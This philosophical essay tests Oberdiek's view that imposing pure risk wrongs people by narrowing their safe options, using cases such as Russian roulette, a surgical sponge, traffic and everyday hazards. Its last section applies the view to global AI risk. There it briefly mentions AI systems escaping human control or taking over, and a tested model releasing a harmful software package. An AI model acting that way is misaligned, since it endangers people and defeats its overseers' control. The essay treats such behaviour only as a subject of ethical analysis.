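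In the second case, a surgeon accidentally leaves a sponge inside a patient. It could cause fatal internal bleeding at any time, and nothing the patient chooses to do will make this more likely. We also have to suppose that nobody could find and remove the sponge, since otherwise asking for a scan would be safer than not asking. Simons accepts that in one sense the sponge dramatically restricts the patient's autonomy, because he might die and never choose anything again. But it doesn't seem to restrict his autonomy in Oberdiek's sense, which concerns whether a person's choices have become less safe to make.

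Suppose the heart patient has a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year if he lives quietly and a 2 in 100 chance if he takes up running, while the sponge patient has a 1 in 100 chance however he lives. If both live quietly, they are in equal danger. The heart patient has also lost the option of running safely, so the first surgeon took a little more from her patient than the second did from his. But on Oberdiek's account, the lost option is supposed to explain the whole complaint, so the sponge patient may have no complaint at all.

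### The gun and the device

In another of Simons's cases, the victim's choices do matter, but counting the closed options gives the wrong answer. You are sitting in a chair and plan to stay there for a while. In one version, someone fires a gun that will kill you only if you sit perfectly still. In the other, someone sets up a device that will kill you if you move at all. The gun closes one option and the device closes all the others. If the number of closed options matters most, the device is much worse. Simons finds this implausible, because the gun is so much more likely to kill you.

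Suppose that over the next minute you could sit still or move in one of ten ways, and there is a 99% chance that you will sit still. The gun would kill you only if you sat still, so your chance of dying from it is 99%, while the device would kill you only if you moved, which gives a 1% chance. The device closes ten times as many options as the gun, but the gun is 99 times as likely to kill you.

Oberdiek can't easily treat the device as a marginal case. In the note where he concedes that a trap in a remote forest takes nothing from a city dweller, he also describes the opposite extreme, "narrowing one's options down to that which one actually exercises", and says that something short of this must already reduce a person's autonomy. The device reaches that extreme, since it leaves you only the option you are taking.

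The verdict doesn't change if both dangers are accidents. This matters because he might suspect that malice is distorting our judgment, as it may have done with the trapper. Suppose one careless builder leaves a beam that is about to fall on your chair, and another removes the floorboards around the chair and leaves only a rug over the hole. Almost anyone sitting there would rather face the second danger.

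Counting options would give the right answer if we weighted each one by how likely you are to take it. Sitting still would then count for 0.99 and the ten movements together for 0.01, so the gun would close 99% of your options and the device 1%. But these percentages are just your chances of dying, so this weighting replaces the loss of options with the probability of harm. It also gives no weight to options that a person is certain not to take, although Oberdiek says those count too. He could instead weight options by their value. Then the gun would be worse only if sitting in the chair were worth more than all ten movements together, which might not be true if one of them were getting up to greet an old friend.

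Simons's verdict depends on the danger being brief. If the device stayed armed for a week, it would in effect imprison you even if you never noticed it, and Oberdiek's description would fit the case much better. You would also be nearly certain to move, so the device would become about as deadly as the gun.

An example from Oberdiek's 2009 article raises a related doubt. Someone fires a gun at you without your knowledge, and the bullet passes just beside your head. Oberdiek says the shot significantly restricted your freedom to move safely, because one move to the left would have killed you. Placani finds this an odd account of what may have been an attempted murder. She agrees that the shot made moving left unacceptable, but thinks this is incidental and that what matters is that someone tried to kill you and could have succeeded.

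A victim can be mistaken about what was wrong, and Placani says her argument doesn't depend on what a victim might feel. A better test is a case where the shot is the same but the victim never had the option. Suppose the bullet passes a man whose head is strapped in place for a medical scan. He couldn't have moved to the left anyway, so the shooter didn't take that option from him. Shooting at him was still no less wrong than shooting at someone who could have moved.

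### Victims who have no range of options

Placani's second objection is that a person may have no acceptable options to lose. She asks us to imagine someone firing a gun at a person in a coma. The shot doesn't reduce the victim's autonomy or her freedom of movement, but it puts her at risk of death and is clearly wrong.

Bowen extends the point to very young children, people with severe mental disabilities and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. They can't lead autonomous lives at the time of the risk, so nobody can reduce their autonomy by removing valuable options. If pure risk matters morally only because it reduces autonomy, then exposing them to a pure risk doesn't matter morally. Bowen thinks this is obviously false, and he also finds it implausible that the same risk should harm an autonomous adult but not a baby. He adds that a kick can harm his dog just as it can harm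 him, yet on the autonomy account a risk could harm only him.

Babies are the easiest of these cases for Oberdiek, because they will probably become autonomous and he can appeal to their open future. But Bowen points out that if someone endangers a baby without hurting it, the baby can still have the autonomous life that was ahead of it.

The account can't appeal to the future choices of someone with advanced dementia, but it might appeal to her past ones. A woman who spent years arranging to live out her life near her children may have an interest in that plan even after she has forgotten it. Still, this seems a roundabout way of explaining why nobody should play Russian roulette with her, and it wouldn't apply to someone severely disabled from birth.

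Oberdiek could say that animals have options in a limited sense. A dog can run in the field or lie by the stove, and a trap in the field makes one of these options unsafe. But he would then need a different account of why options matter, because a dog does not plan its life as Raz's autonomous person does.

The simplest reply is that endangering a baby is wrong for a different reason, perhaps just that the baby might die. But suppose Shooter points her gun at Target and then at Target's baby, pulling the trigger once each time. Whatever makes the second shot wrong seems to make the first wrong too. If the baby's possible death is enough to explain why the second shot was wrong, Target's possible death should be enough to explain why the first was. Oberdiek could insist that Target was also wronged in another way, but this would explain only the difference between the two shots, and many people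 won't see much difference.

The table uses the figures above for the chair and the two operations. Bowen doesn't say what chance of death the baby or the dementia patient faces, so the 1 in 6 in those rows is an assumption carried over from Roulette.

| Case | Options closed | Chance of death | How grave it seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun that kills only if you sit still | 1 of 11 | 99% | Extremely grave |
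| Device that kills only if you move | 10 of 11 | 1% | Serious, but much less so |
| Careless heart operation | Running, smoking and large meals | 1% a year, or 2% for a runner | Grave |
| Sponge | None in particular | 1% a year | About as grave as the heart operation |
| Roulette with a sleeping adult | None in particular | About 17% | Extremely grave |
| Roulette with a baby | None that the baby has yet | About 17% | Extremely grave |
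| Roulette with a person who has advanced dementia | Few or none | About 17% | Extremely grave |

The last column follows the chance of death fairly closely, allowing for how long each danger lasts, but it hardly follows the number of closed options. Oberdiek might object to the entry "none in particular", because a risk that threatens someone whatever she does could be closing all her options at once.

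### If the risk closes every option at once

This reply is right about some cases. Suppose that someone has poisoned Target, and she is certain to die at midnight whatever she does. Her trip on Friday and everything else she might have done after midnight are no longer real options. The poisoner closed these options even though none of Target's choices affects the danger. It would be strange if a trap could close a path but a fatal poison could not close any options.

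The difficulty comes with smaller chances, because a risk that affects all of a person's options equally seems to close either all of them or none. On the possibility reading, a sponge with any chance of killing the patient closes every option. On the threshold reading, it closes every option if the risk is high enough and otherwise none. On the graded reading, it closes none but makes every option slightly worse.

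Saying that the surgeon closed all of the man's safe options by leaving a sponge in his body leads to strange results. Suppose the man runs a shop, raises two children and dies of something else thirty years later. On this view he spent those years with no safe options, and had even less autonomy than Raz's man in the pit, who could at least safely decide when to eat. And if Beth drove past drunk while he was on the sidewalk, she would close none of his safe options, because the surgeon had already closed them all. But he has as much reason as anyone else to object to drunk drivers.

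Closing off all of someone's options also isn't enough to make an act as wrong as Roulette. Suppose that instead of fetching the gun, Shooter gives Target a drug that paralyzes her for one second while she sleeps and has no other effect. For that second Target can do nothing, so the drug closes off her options at least as thoroughly as the gun did. Drugging her is wrong, but playing Russian roulette with her is far worse, and the obvious difference is that only the gun could have killed her.

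The alternative is that an equal risk closes no options, which fits Oberdiek's idea that a decisive reason against an option closes it. If a restaurant adds the same charge to every dish, the charge gives a customer no reason to order the soup rather than the fish. It might give her a reason to eat elsewhere, but the man with the sponge has no option that avoids the risk. The sponge gives him no reason to prefer one option to another, so it is hard to see how it could rule any out. If it rules none out, the surgeon has not reduced the patient's autonomy in Oberdiek's sense, and the account does not explain what the patient could complain about.

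A person's options aren't all equally safe, so on the threshold reading a sponge could close some of them and leave the rest open. Suppose an option closes when its yearly risk of death exceeds 1 in 100, and the sponge adds 1 in 200 to the risk of every option. A mountaineer who already faced a risk of 1 in 150 would now be above the threshold, while someone who stayed at home and read would not. This avoids the all-or-none result, but the surgeon would then have wronged the mountaineer and not the person at home, although the sponge is just as likely to kill either of them.

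The same dilemma arises for any danger that people can't avoid by choosing differently, including the danger some people think AI poses to everyone.

### Safety and ways of being

Another reply is that safety is part of what makes any option acceptable. Rowe describes the interest at stake in Oberdiek's book as an interest in having enough *safe* options, and Raz held that autonomy requires options to be acceptable as well as numerous. On this view, the man with the sponge can still open his shop and walk his children to school, but he can no longer do either safely, and that safety was part of what made them worth doing.

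This describes his situation well, however many options he has. Imagine that surgeons leave identical sponges in a wealthy retired traveler and in a monk who has promised never to leave his monastery. The traveler has perhaps a thousand times as many options, and the sponge makes all of them less safe. If each one counted as a separate loss, the traveler would have lost far more than the monk. If we count only the share of their options that became less safe, the loss is the same for both, but then it depends only on how likely the sponge is to kill them. Saying that all his options are less safe would then be another way of saying that he is more likely to die.

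Oberdiek could also appeal to his broad definition of an option. In another note to the 2012 article, he writes that the ways people choose to be matter as much to autonomy as the things they choose to do. He takes the phrase "doings and beings" from the economist Amartya Sen, whose capabilities approach judges people's well-being partly by what they are able to do and be. Perhaps Shooter and the surgeon closed off a way of being, such as being healthy or being safe from sudden death.

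However, Oberdiek's note concerns ways that a person *chooses* to be. Someone can choose to be a vegetarian, a parent or a recluse, and the sponge no more prevents these than it prevents opening a shop. Nobody chooses to be free of surgical sponges. If being safe counts as an option anyway, every pure risk closes at least that one, since imposing a risk on people makes them less safe. The account would then cover Roulette, the sponge and even the baby, who can be safe without choosing to be. But risks would then be objectionable because they take away the option of not being at risk, which is close to assuming what Oberdiek set out to explain. This explanation would also have little to do with autonomy, because the baby isn't planning a life.

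### One reason among several

The most modest reply is that closing off options is one reason among others against imposing risks. A comment beneath Sebok's Jotwell review of the 2012 article, which uses the same example of the gun and the device, says that Oberdiek's argument may identify "one reason among many". Simons is willing to grant that the careless heart surgeon limited her patient's freedom, and Placani accepts that risks are wrongful when they damage autonomy. All of them can accept that a hidden trap takes an option from people who might have used the path.

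Oberdiek has already accepted part of this, since he says his central point is only that some risks reduce a person's options. But the exception he had in mind was the trap in the forest, where a city dweller plausibly has little to complain about. Roulette is a much more awkward exception because Target has as strong a complaint as anyone could have about a risk that didn't hurt her. Bowen concludes, more cautiously, that even if lost autonomy sometimes makes a risk harmful, it can't be what gives pure risks in general their moral significance.

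If Oberdiek accepts this, his account is most useful for lasting dangers that people could avoid, such as the contaminated lake. The woman who had trained to swim across it lost something that her chance of being poisoned doesn't capture. Beth would have two reasons not to drive, that she might kill Adam and that she would make it unsafe for him to step off the curb. For the reasons that the gun and the device bring out, the first would be far stronger.

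Accepting other reasons would also reopen the conflict between Griffin and Kumar that Oberdiek wanted to settle. If Shooter didn't close any of Target's options, Oberdiek must either find some other difference that the gun made to her life, as Griffin would require, or agree with Kumar that Shooter could wrong her without making any difference to her life.

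## Everyday risks and the worry that the account condemns too much

Suppose a woman lights the gas under a kettle, drives to the airport and flies to see her sister. The stove could explode and kill her next-door neighbor, the car could hit a pedestrian, and the plane could crash into a house. None of this happens, and almost nobody would say that she wronged anyone.

Russian roulette and the surgical sponge are hard cases for Oberdiek because they are grave risks that seem to close no particular option. The risks this woman imposed during her morning are a problem for him because they are so slight. If even the slightest chance of harm closes an option, she reduced the autonomy of several thousand strangers that morning, and many of them reduced hers. If very slight chances close no options, she reduced no one's autonomy, and Oberdiek can't explain why slight risks need any justification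 at all.

### The kettle and the neighbor

Suppose the stove has a 1 in 1 billion chance of killing the neighbor that morning. On the possibility reading, this risk closes off her living room as a safe option. But the building has twenty stoves, so the room was already closed off on most mornings, like the ridge before the quarry opened. If an option can be closed off more than once, all twenty tenants close off her living room. If it can't, only the first tenant to make tea does, and the other nineteen have nothing to justify.

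The threshold reading gives a more sensible verdict, because any plausible threshold lies far above 1 in 1 billion, so the neighbor has lost nothing. It does less well with pointless risks. Suppose another tenant lights his stove every morning with nothing on it, for no reason, imposing the same risk. His neighbors could fairly expect him to have some reason, however small, but the threshold reading doesn't require one.

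The graded reading can account for both tenants. Each makes sitting in the living room worse by about a billionth. A cup of tea easily justifies that, but the other man has no justification for it. This seems right about slight risks. But, as in the ridge case, the verdicts depend only on the chance of death.

### Which risks reduce autonomy

Oberdiek's first defense is that an act can need a justification without being wrong, as with the speeding ambulance. A dentist who drills into a tooth needs a justification and normally has one, as does a woman who boils a kettle. This is a good answer to the objection that the account forbids cooking. People never explain to their neighbors why they boil a kettle, but a justification can exist without anyone stating it. However, the dentist clearly does something to the patient, and Oberdiek still has to show that the woman does something to her neighbor.

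His second defense is to concede that some risks, like the trap in a remote forest, reduce nobody's autonomy. The trap would injure the city dweller if he stepped on it, but the risk is trivial because he has no use for that patch of forest. The neighbor has a great deal of use for her living room, and the stove's risk is trivial because it almost certainly won't injure her. Most everyday risks are like the stove's, since they threaten people in their homes, on sidewalks and at work, so an exemption for options that hardly matter doesn't cover them. If Oberdiek also exempts them because the odds are so low, he returns to a threshold, and the tenant again needs no reason for imposing the risk.

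In his 2009 article, Oberdiek tried to say more generally which risks reduce autonomy. As Steigleder explains in *Risk and Rights* (2012), a risk reduces a person's autonomy when taking certain courses of action would lead her to harm. Oberdiek imagines a model of car whose red versions all explode in use, while the blue ones never do. A buyer can't acceptably choose a red one, whether or not she knows about the explosions. Explosions are less frequent across the whole model than among the red cars, but Oberdiek thinks he needn't choose between the two frequencies. Being able to group the cars this way at all shows that there are particular routes to harm, and those routes restrict her.

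Steigleder objects that some risks can harm only some of the people who bear them. Suppose a chemical in the air of a workplace makes a quarter of adults seriously ill because of a trait nobody can identify. The air is harmless to the other three quarters, so it is hard to say which of their options the employer closed. Yet the employer exposed everyone without knowing who had the trait, and each of them seems to have a complaint about that.

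Steigleder also objects that some losses of options wrong nobody. When a utility company digs up a sidewalk, the holes restrict where pedestrians can safely step, much as traps would. Pedestrians care about being able to see the holes and having a safe way past. Steigleder concludes that the danger of harm, not the restriction, makes a risk objectionable. This example is weaker than the case of the chemical, because Oberdiek can reply that the company's restriction also needs a justification and that mending the pipes provides one.

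Ordinary driving causes a worse problem for the test. The option that Beth most clearly closed to Adam was stepping off the curb as she passed. A sober taxi driver taking her home would have closed it too if he had passed at the same distance, since nobody can stop a car within a few feet. So closing that option can't be what made her drive worse than a taxi ride. Her slow reflexes did close a little more. At 30 miles an hour, reacting one second late adds 44 feet to the stopping distance, so for a moment Adam couldn't safely have stepped out along an extra 44 feet of road. But a sober man driving a heavily loaded truck may also need extra road to stop, and nobody would consider his driving as bad as Beth's. Beth was much more likely than the taxi driver or the truck driver to kill someone who stayed on the sidewalk.

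### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In his 2017 book, Oberdiek relies less on sorting risks by the options they close. Simons reports in his Jotwell review that Oberdiek treats rights as the conclusions of moral arguments instead of their premises. On this view, we first ask whether people may impose a certain risk, and the answer determines whether the person exposed to it has a right against it. We don't start with a right against risk and then look for exceptions.

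Oberdiek also rejects Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. On her view, someone who takes a stranger's boat to save a drowning child infringes the owner's right but doesn't violate it, because taking the boat is permissible. Without that distinction, it seems that a permissible risk doesn't go against anyone's rights. If so, the woman with the kettle didn't wrong her neighbor, and people don't constantly wrong one another by imposing permissible everyday risks.

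Oberdiek's test of permissibility is contractualist. A risk is permissible if no person, considering the activity's benefits and disadvantages to them, could reasonably reject a principle that allows it. The usual alternative is cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everybody's gains and losses. Suppose a factory leaves the guard off a machine. This saves each of a million customers ten cents and exposes one worker to a danger he would want $50,000 to accept. The savings total $100,000, so cost-benefit analysis favors leaving the guard off. But the worker can reasonably reject a principle that allows this, since he faces a serious danger and no customer has more than ten cents at stake.

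Most people would find it hard to reject a principle that allows careful driving, because they travel in cars themselves or eat food that arrives by truck. An Amish farmer who rejects modern transportation is a harder case, because he bears some of the danger from traffic and doesn't seem to benefit from it. Oberdiek replies that in judging a risky practice we have to consider "any activity with the same risk profile". The farmer probably keeps a horse that could bolt into a crowd and an oil lamp that could set fire to the barn next door. He benefits from a general permission to impose risks of about that size, so he couldn't reasonably reject it.

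Simons finds this reply promising but worries that it brings back the adding up of benefits across people that Oberdiek criticizes elsewhere. Whether it does depends on whose benefits count. If the farmer himself gains more from risky activities in general than he loses by bearing his share of the danger, the argument doesn't need to add one person's benefits to another's. If the argument is that such activities benefit people on the whole, other people's gains can outweigh the farmer's loss, as they would have outweighed the factory worker's. Oberdiek seems to mean that each person gains, because he says that people who stay out of a particular risky practice still gain from imposing risks as such. But then he has to account for people who gain very little. A hermit who imposes almost no risk on anyone and wants few of the things that risky activities provide might lose more than she gains,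 and it isn't clear why she couldn't reject the whole arrangement.

A contractualist could answer the hermit by comparing people one at a time. A ban on driving would burden a man who lives forty miles from a hospital far more than the traffic burdens her, even without adding his loss to anyone else's. The legal scholar Gregory Keating objects to the assumption that we must either forbid all trade-offs where lives are at risk or think about risk in economic terms, and a comparison between two people does neither. On this approach Oberdiek wouldn't need the wider class of activities, whose boundaries are unclear. If only the size of the risk counts, driving an ambulance belongs in the same class as driving around the block all night for no reason. Simons describes the class as activities with similar benefits and risks, which excludes the pointless driving, but the more closely the benefits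 have to match, the nearer the class comes to including only the vehicles that the farmer doesn't use.

Simons also thinks Oberdiek's rule about describing risks in their gravest form may condemn too much. The rule protects people who bear risks from people who impose them, but most people do both. The rule has more force for a pedestrian who never drives. Where risks are reciprocal and many people share the benefits, Simons suspects the rule is too strict. He complains that Oberdiek largely neglects the question of how to distribute risks fairly.

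Reciprocity doesn't settle much by itself, though. Steigleder points out that an exchange of equal risks between drivers leaves out pedestrians and cyclists who don't drive. He also considers the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's broader proposal that people may exchange different risks if the potential harms are about equal, but he replies that it is difficult to know whether they are. The same is true of Oberdiek's farmer, whose horse would have to be very dangerous to pose as much risk as the local highway.

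### The problem of paralysis

Anyone who believes in a right against risk faces a version of this difficulty. The American political philosopher Robert Nozick was the first to discuss the role of risk in moral rights, according to Stockholm University's description of a research project on rights and risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them. He thought the question especially hard for a tradition that holds that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights, because people who set no minimum size for a harm have no obvious reason to set a minimum probability.

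Thomson later discussed what she called the "risk thesis", which holds that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. Her best-known example was a gas stove that might explode and kill a neighbor. The problem of paralysis is that if lighting the stove violates the neighbor's rights, and nobody may ever violate a right, then nobody may cook, drive or do much else.

Holm's *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two responses to this problem. The first holds that imposing a risk violates a right only above some threshold. Like the threshold reading of a closed option, it implies that the tenant with the pointless flame violates no right. The second holds that rights aren't absolute, so people may sometimes infringe them but must then pay compensation. David McCarthy defends the risk thesis in a similar way, and thinks it has no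 absurd consequences as long as rights aren't absolute. Oberdiek can't easily accept the second response, because it relies on a distinction he rejects, between infringing a right and violating it.

Steigleder tries to avoid both by starting from two rights. People have a right that others not expose them to risks of significant harm without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that impose risks on others. He calls a risk an F-risk, for freedom, if a general ban on it would restrict people's freedom too much, and people may generally impose such risks. He calls it a W-risk, for well-being, if a general permission would damage well-being too much, and W-risks are forbidden unless there is a special reason to allow them. No ban on risk covers F-risks to begin with, so they are not exceptions to one.

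Some F-risks threaten only moderate harm, or damage that money can repair almost completely. A person with a bad cold may infect others, but in Steigleder's view she doesn't generally have to isolate herself, because isolation would usually burden her much more than a cold would burden them. Other F-risks threaten death, but the person imposing them has enough control to be sufficiently certain that nobody will get hurt. Steigleder puts careful driving in this group, along with Thomson's stove if its owner maintains the pipes. If the driver stops paying attention, the same trip becomes a W-risk.

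This gives a reason for drawing the line in one place instead of another, which Nozick thought was missing. But the word "sufficiently" implicitly refers to a probability. Steigleder says that the traffic rules make it possible, at least in principle, for an attentive driver to be sure of not hitting any pedestrian who obeys them. A three-year-old chasing a ball doesn't obey them, and even attentive drivers sometimes kill children. If careful driving is permissible anyway, that must be partly because such deaths are rare, and Steigleder would then also need a view about how rare they must be.

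Flying is a harder case for him than driving, because he classes a risk as a W-risk if it could kill a great many people, even when it appears controllable. A plane full of fuel above a town seems to qualify. He does allow W-risks that belong to a social practice if the practice leaves each affected person's rights better protected overall. He adds that society must act as an insurer for the people who get hurt. On that view, the flight to see the sister is permissible only because air travel leaves the rights of the people below better protected overall, including those who have never flown.

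### One car and all the cars

Suppose, with made-up but fairly realistic figures, that in a country of 100 million people drivers cover 1 trillion miles a year and kill 2,000 pedestrians. That is one death per 500 million miles, so a ten-mile trip has a 1 in 50 million chance of killing a pedestrian. If the driver passes 200 people on the way, each has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of being killed.

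The walker faces a much greater danger, because she meets so many cars. Two thousand deaths a year among 100 million people give the average person a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed each year, during which, on these figures, she encounters about 200,000 passing cars. If she goes out 250 times a year, each walk carries a chance of 1 in 12.5 million. The last column applies a threshold of 1 in 100,000, one of the two used in the quarry example.

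| What she does | Chance that a car kills her | Closed at 1 in 100,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Walks past one car | 1 in 10 billion | No |
| Takes one walk | 1 in 12.5 million | No |
| Walks regularly for a year | 1 in 50,000 | Yes |
| Walks regularly for fifty years | About 1 in 1,000 | Yes |

Each walk is open to her, but a year of such walks is not. Oberdiek can't count only single walks as options, because he includes ways of being, and going through life on foot is surely one of those. He could set a separate threshold for each length of time, such as fifty times as much risk over fifty years as over one. But then the account would depend on a rate of risk, and that rate would work equally well without any appeal to options.

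Holm's second strategy is to compensate the people put at risk. On the same figures, if a death calls for $10 million in compensation, the driver owes about 20 cents for her trip, or a tenth of a cent to each person she passed, and nobody could hand out such small sums. A government could tax driving at 2 cents a mile and pay the money to people whom drivers injure, but then the people who were only at risk would get nothing. This scheme is closer to the insurance that Steigleder wants, and as a policy it is more sensible.

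The contractualist test also gives different results depending on when we apply it. Some 2,000 walkers will die next year, and each will lose far more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of death suggests. If we judged their objections by what happens to them, any of them could reject driving, and paralysis would return. Oberdiek measures risk by the evidence available beforehand, and nobody can say in advance who the 2,000 are, so he can say that each walker may object only to the risk. This may well be right, but it implies that driving was justifiable to the people it killed because nobody could foresee that they would be the ones to die.

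The harder question for Oberdiek is whether many permissible risks can jointly close an option that none of them closes alone. Suppose an old man lives across the road from a pharmacy, just past a sharp bend, and needs 25 seconds to cross. For years a car came by every ten minutes. Now one comes every ten seconds, all day, and every driver is sober and within the speed limit. The man has his prescriptions delivered, never tries to cross and never notices the change. He has still lost the option of crossing, about as completely as if someone had built a wall. No single driver took it from him, because removing any one car would still leave no gap longer than 20 seconds.

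Closed options explain this loss much better than they explain what Beth did to Adam. The loss lasts, it concerns something the old man could well have wanted to do, and it isn't reflected in his chance of being killed, which is close to zero as long as he stays on his side. But if a driver needs a justification only for options that she herself closes, none of these drivers needs one.

Steigleder calls risks of this kind cumulative. His example is the damage that exhaust fumes do to people's health. Because the fumes from one car make no relevant difference, and a person who gives up driving doesn't end the danger, Steigleder thinks each driver contributes to the risk without imposing it. He assigns the problem to governments, which can regulate traffic as a whole.

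Oberdiek's contractualist test can reach a similar result if we apply it to the right principle. The old man would find it hard to reject a principle that lets one more careful driver pass, because that car makes no difference to him. He could easily reject one that lets traffic grow without limit and without a pedestrian crossing, since a crossing would delay each driver by perhaps half a minute. This argument adds up the dangers that many drivers create for one man, not the benefits that many people receive, so it avoids the aggregation that worried Simons. His complaint would then be mainly against whoever is responsible for the road and failed to put in a crossing. Yet Oberdiek set out to explain why people who impose risks owe something to those they endanger, and the risk to the old man comes from the drivers rather than the local council.

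## Whether global AI risk narrows anyone's options

The traffic that cut the old man off from the pharmacy endangered anyone who tried to cross one stretch of road. Some researchers think that the companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) are endangering everyone, because systems much more capable than people could escape human control and kill us or take over. Even if these researchers are right, imposing that risk wrongs people in the way Oberdiek describes only if it leaves them with fewer safe options.

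### Arguments about consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with you and two close relatives riding in a taxi toward a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, deciding whether to release the AI model GPT-5, which OpenAI has since released. Nobody knows the probability of catastrophe in Altman's case, and GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes. But eight billion lives are at stake, and the taxi driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would put at risk.

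Häggström asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think that everyone must consent individually. If each person had a veto, nobody could carry out a project that affects many people, but without vetoes some people will bear a risk they never accepted.

In *Ethical risk for AI*, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the ethics of risk to AI systems more generally. They argue that people who decide how an AI system's risks affect others have responsibilities, and that meeting them keeps these people from dominating those who depend on their decisions. This concern about domination is close to Oberdiek's suggestion that someone who imposes a risk claims authority over another person's options.

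In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that a deontologist, who judges acts by duties and rights as well as by results, can hardly oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy, because building it "simply raises the possibility that people may die". Oberdiek's account would partly answer this, since on his view raising that possibility can wrong people by closing off their safe options, even if no one dies. The charge is weaker still if deontologists accept a contractualist standard, which can forbid one risk and permit another.

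None of these arguments depends on anyone having lost an option. To get from them to the kind of complaint Oberdiek describes, we have to apply his account to AI separately and see which options, if any, the danger closes off.

### A danger that no choice avoids

Suppose a nurse in Lisbon has never heard that AI might be dangerous, and that AI development gives her a 1 in 100 chance of dying in a catastrophe by 2050. She couldn't lower that chance by moving to the Azores, changing jobs or throwing away her phone. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had released a harmful software package. That package was much more like a trap, because it directly endangered only people who installed it.

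On the possibility reading, any possibility of harm closes an option, so AI development has closed all the nurse's options. But almost everything else people do also closes all the nurse's options, and everyone else's. Häggström points out that whenever he crosses a street, there is a minute chance that he sets off a chain of events leading to a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War.

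On the threshold reading, a risk that affects all options equally closes either all of them or none, as with the surgical sponge. Häggström discusses a threshold for AI risk from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of AI's benefits. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. But this threshold is for deciding whether AI development should continue, not whether a person's options are closed. A 3% chance of extinction could be an excellent reason to stop the companies and still give the nurse no reason to change her dinner plans.

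On the graded reading, each of her options is about 1% worse. That loss is the same size as her chance of dying, and it would be no larger if the danger threatened everybody rather than her alone. Häggström calculates that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would kill 8,000 on average, although he hesitates to rely on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. On Oberdiek's account, each person's options are only a millionth worse, and a contractualist who compares people one at a time doesn't add these losses together. If an ordinary walk beside traffic carries a 1 in 12.5 million chance of death, each person's complaint is about as strong as that of someone who has taken a dozen such walks.

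### Plans that need decades

The danger might affect some options more than others, though, because it builds up over time. Plans that take decades to succeed have longer in which to fail. If AI development damages these plans more than short ones, it has changed how the nurse's options compare with one another, even though none of them would make her safe.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives estimates, for different dates, of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They come from a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The table gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans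 at both mental and physical tasks. The plans in the table are added for illustration.

| Plan begun now | Pays off by | Chance of catastrophe, rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe, slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A four-year training course | 2030 | 1% | 0.08% |
| Raising a child to adulthood | 2050 | 5% | 1% |
| A seed collection for farmers at the end of the century | 2100 | 10% | 2% |

These differences can change which plan is best. Suppose a woman is choosing between a long training, worth 100 to her, whose benefits come in 2050, and a shorter one, worth 97, whose benefits come in 2030. Suppose too that a catastrophe would ruin either. If AI progress is rapid, the risk lowers the value of the long training to 95 and of the short one to about 96, so she has slightly more reason to choose the short one, even if she has never heard of the danger. If progress is slow, the values are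 99 and about 97, and the long training is still better.

This is the best case for saying that AI development narrows people's options, but it is weak when applied to the plans that matter most. The danger changed the woman's best choice only because the two trainings were almost equally good for her, so she had a good substitute for the one she lost. A couple who want a child far more than anything else still have excellent reason to have one even if the chance of catastrophe is 5%. For most of history, about half of all children died before they grew up, and nobody thinks that people then lacked the option of becoming parents.

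The timing of a plan's benefits also matters more than its length. Parents, for example, enjoy their child long before 2050. If a plan's benefits are spread evenly over the years until then, and the cumulative risk rises evenly to 5%, the plan loses about 2.5% of its expected value, compared with 5% if all the benefits come at the end.

Any lasting danger has a similar effect. If the surgical sponge gives the patient a 1% chance of dying each year, he has about a 4% chance of dying before he finishes a four-year plan and about a 21% chance of dying before he finishes a 24-year one. The sponge therefore threatens his long plans more than his short ones, which gives Oberdiek's account more support than Simons's example first suggests. Shooter's single shot at Target, by contrast, threatened the next morning's breakfast and a trip thirty years later equally. But the sponge threatens the patient's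 long plans more only because he is more likely to die before they would pay off, and describing this as a loss of options adds little.

The seed collection is a better example for Oberdiek. Suppose a botanist founds it at the age of eighty. She will die long before 2100, but her death won't defeat her purpose, because farmers will still be able to use the seeds. Suppose also that she faces either a 1% chance that everybody dies together or a separate 1% chance of death for each person. In both cases she is equally likely to be killed, and on average eighty million people die. But in the second case there will almost certainly be farmers left. Only the first risk threatens her purpose, and her own chance of being killed doesn't capture that. If Feinberg is right that a person's good can outlast their life, the defeat of that purpose would be a loss to her.

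Even so, the risk makes her option worse but doesn't close it. Suppose half of all such collections fail by 2100 because the money runs out. If a catastrophe would certainly destroy hers, a 10% risk of one lowers its chance of surviving to 2100 from 50% to 45%, and founding it is still sensible.

### What a reasonable person would make of the experts

Most of the evidence about the danger from AI that is available to Oberdiek's reasonable person is opinion. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers about this danger since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and the group analyzed 1,580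 responses.

The main question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The group warns that its sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in those venues.

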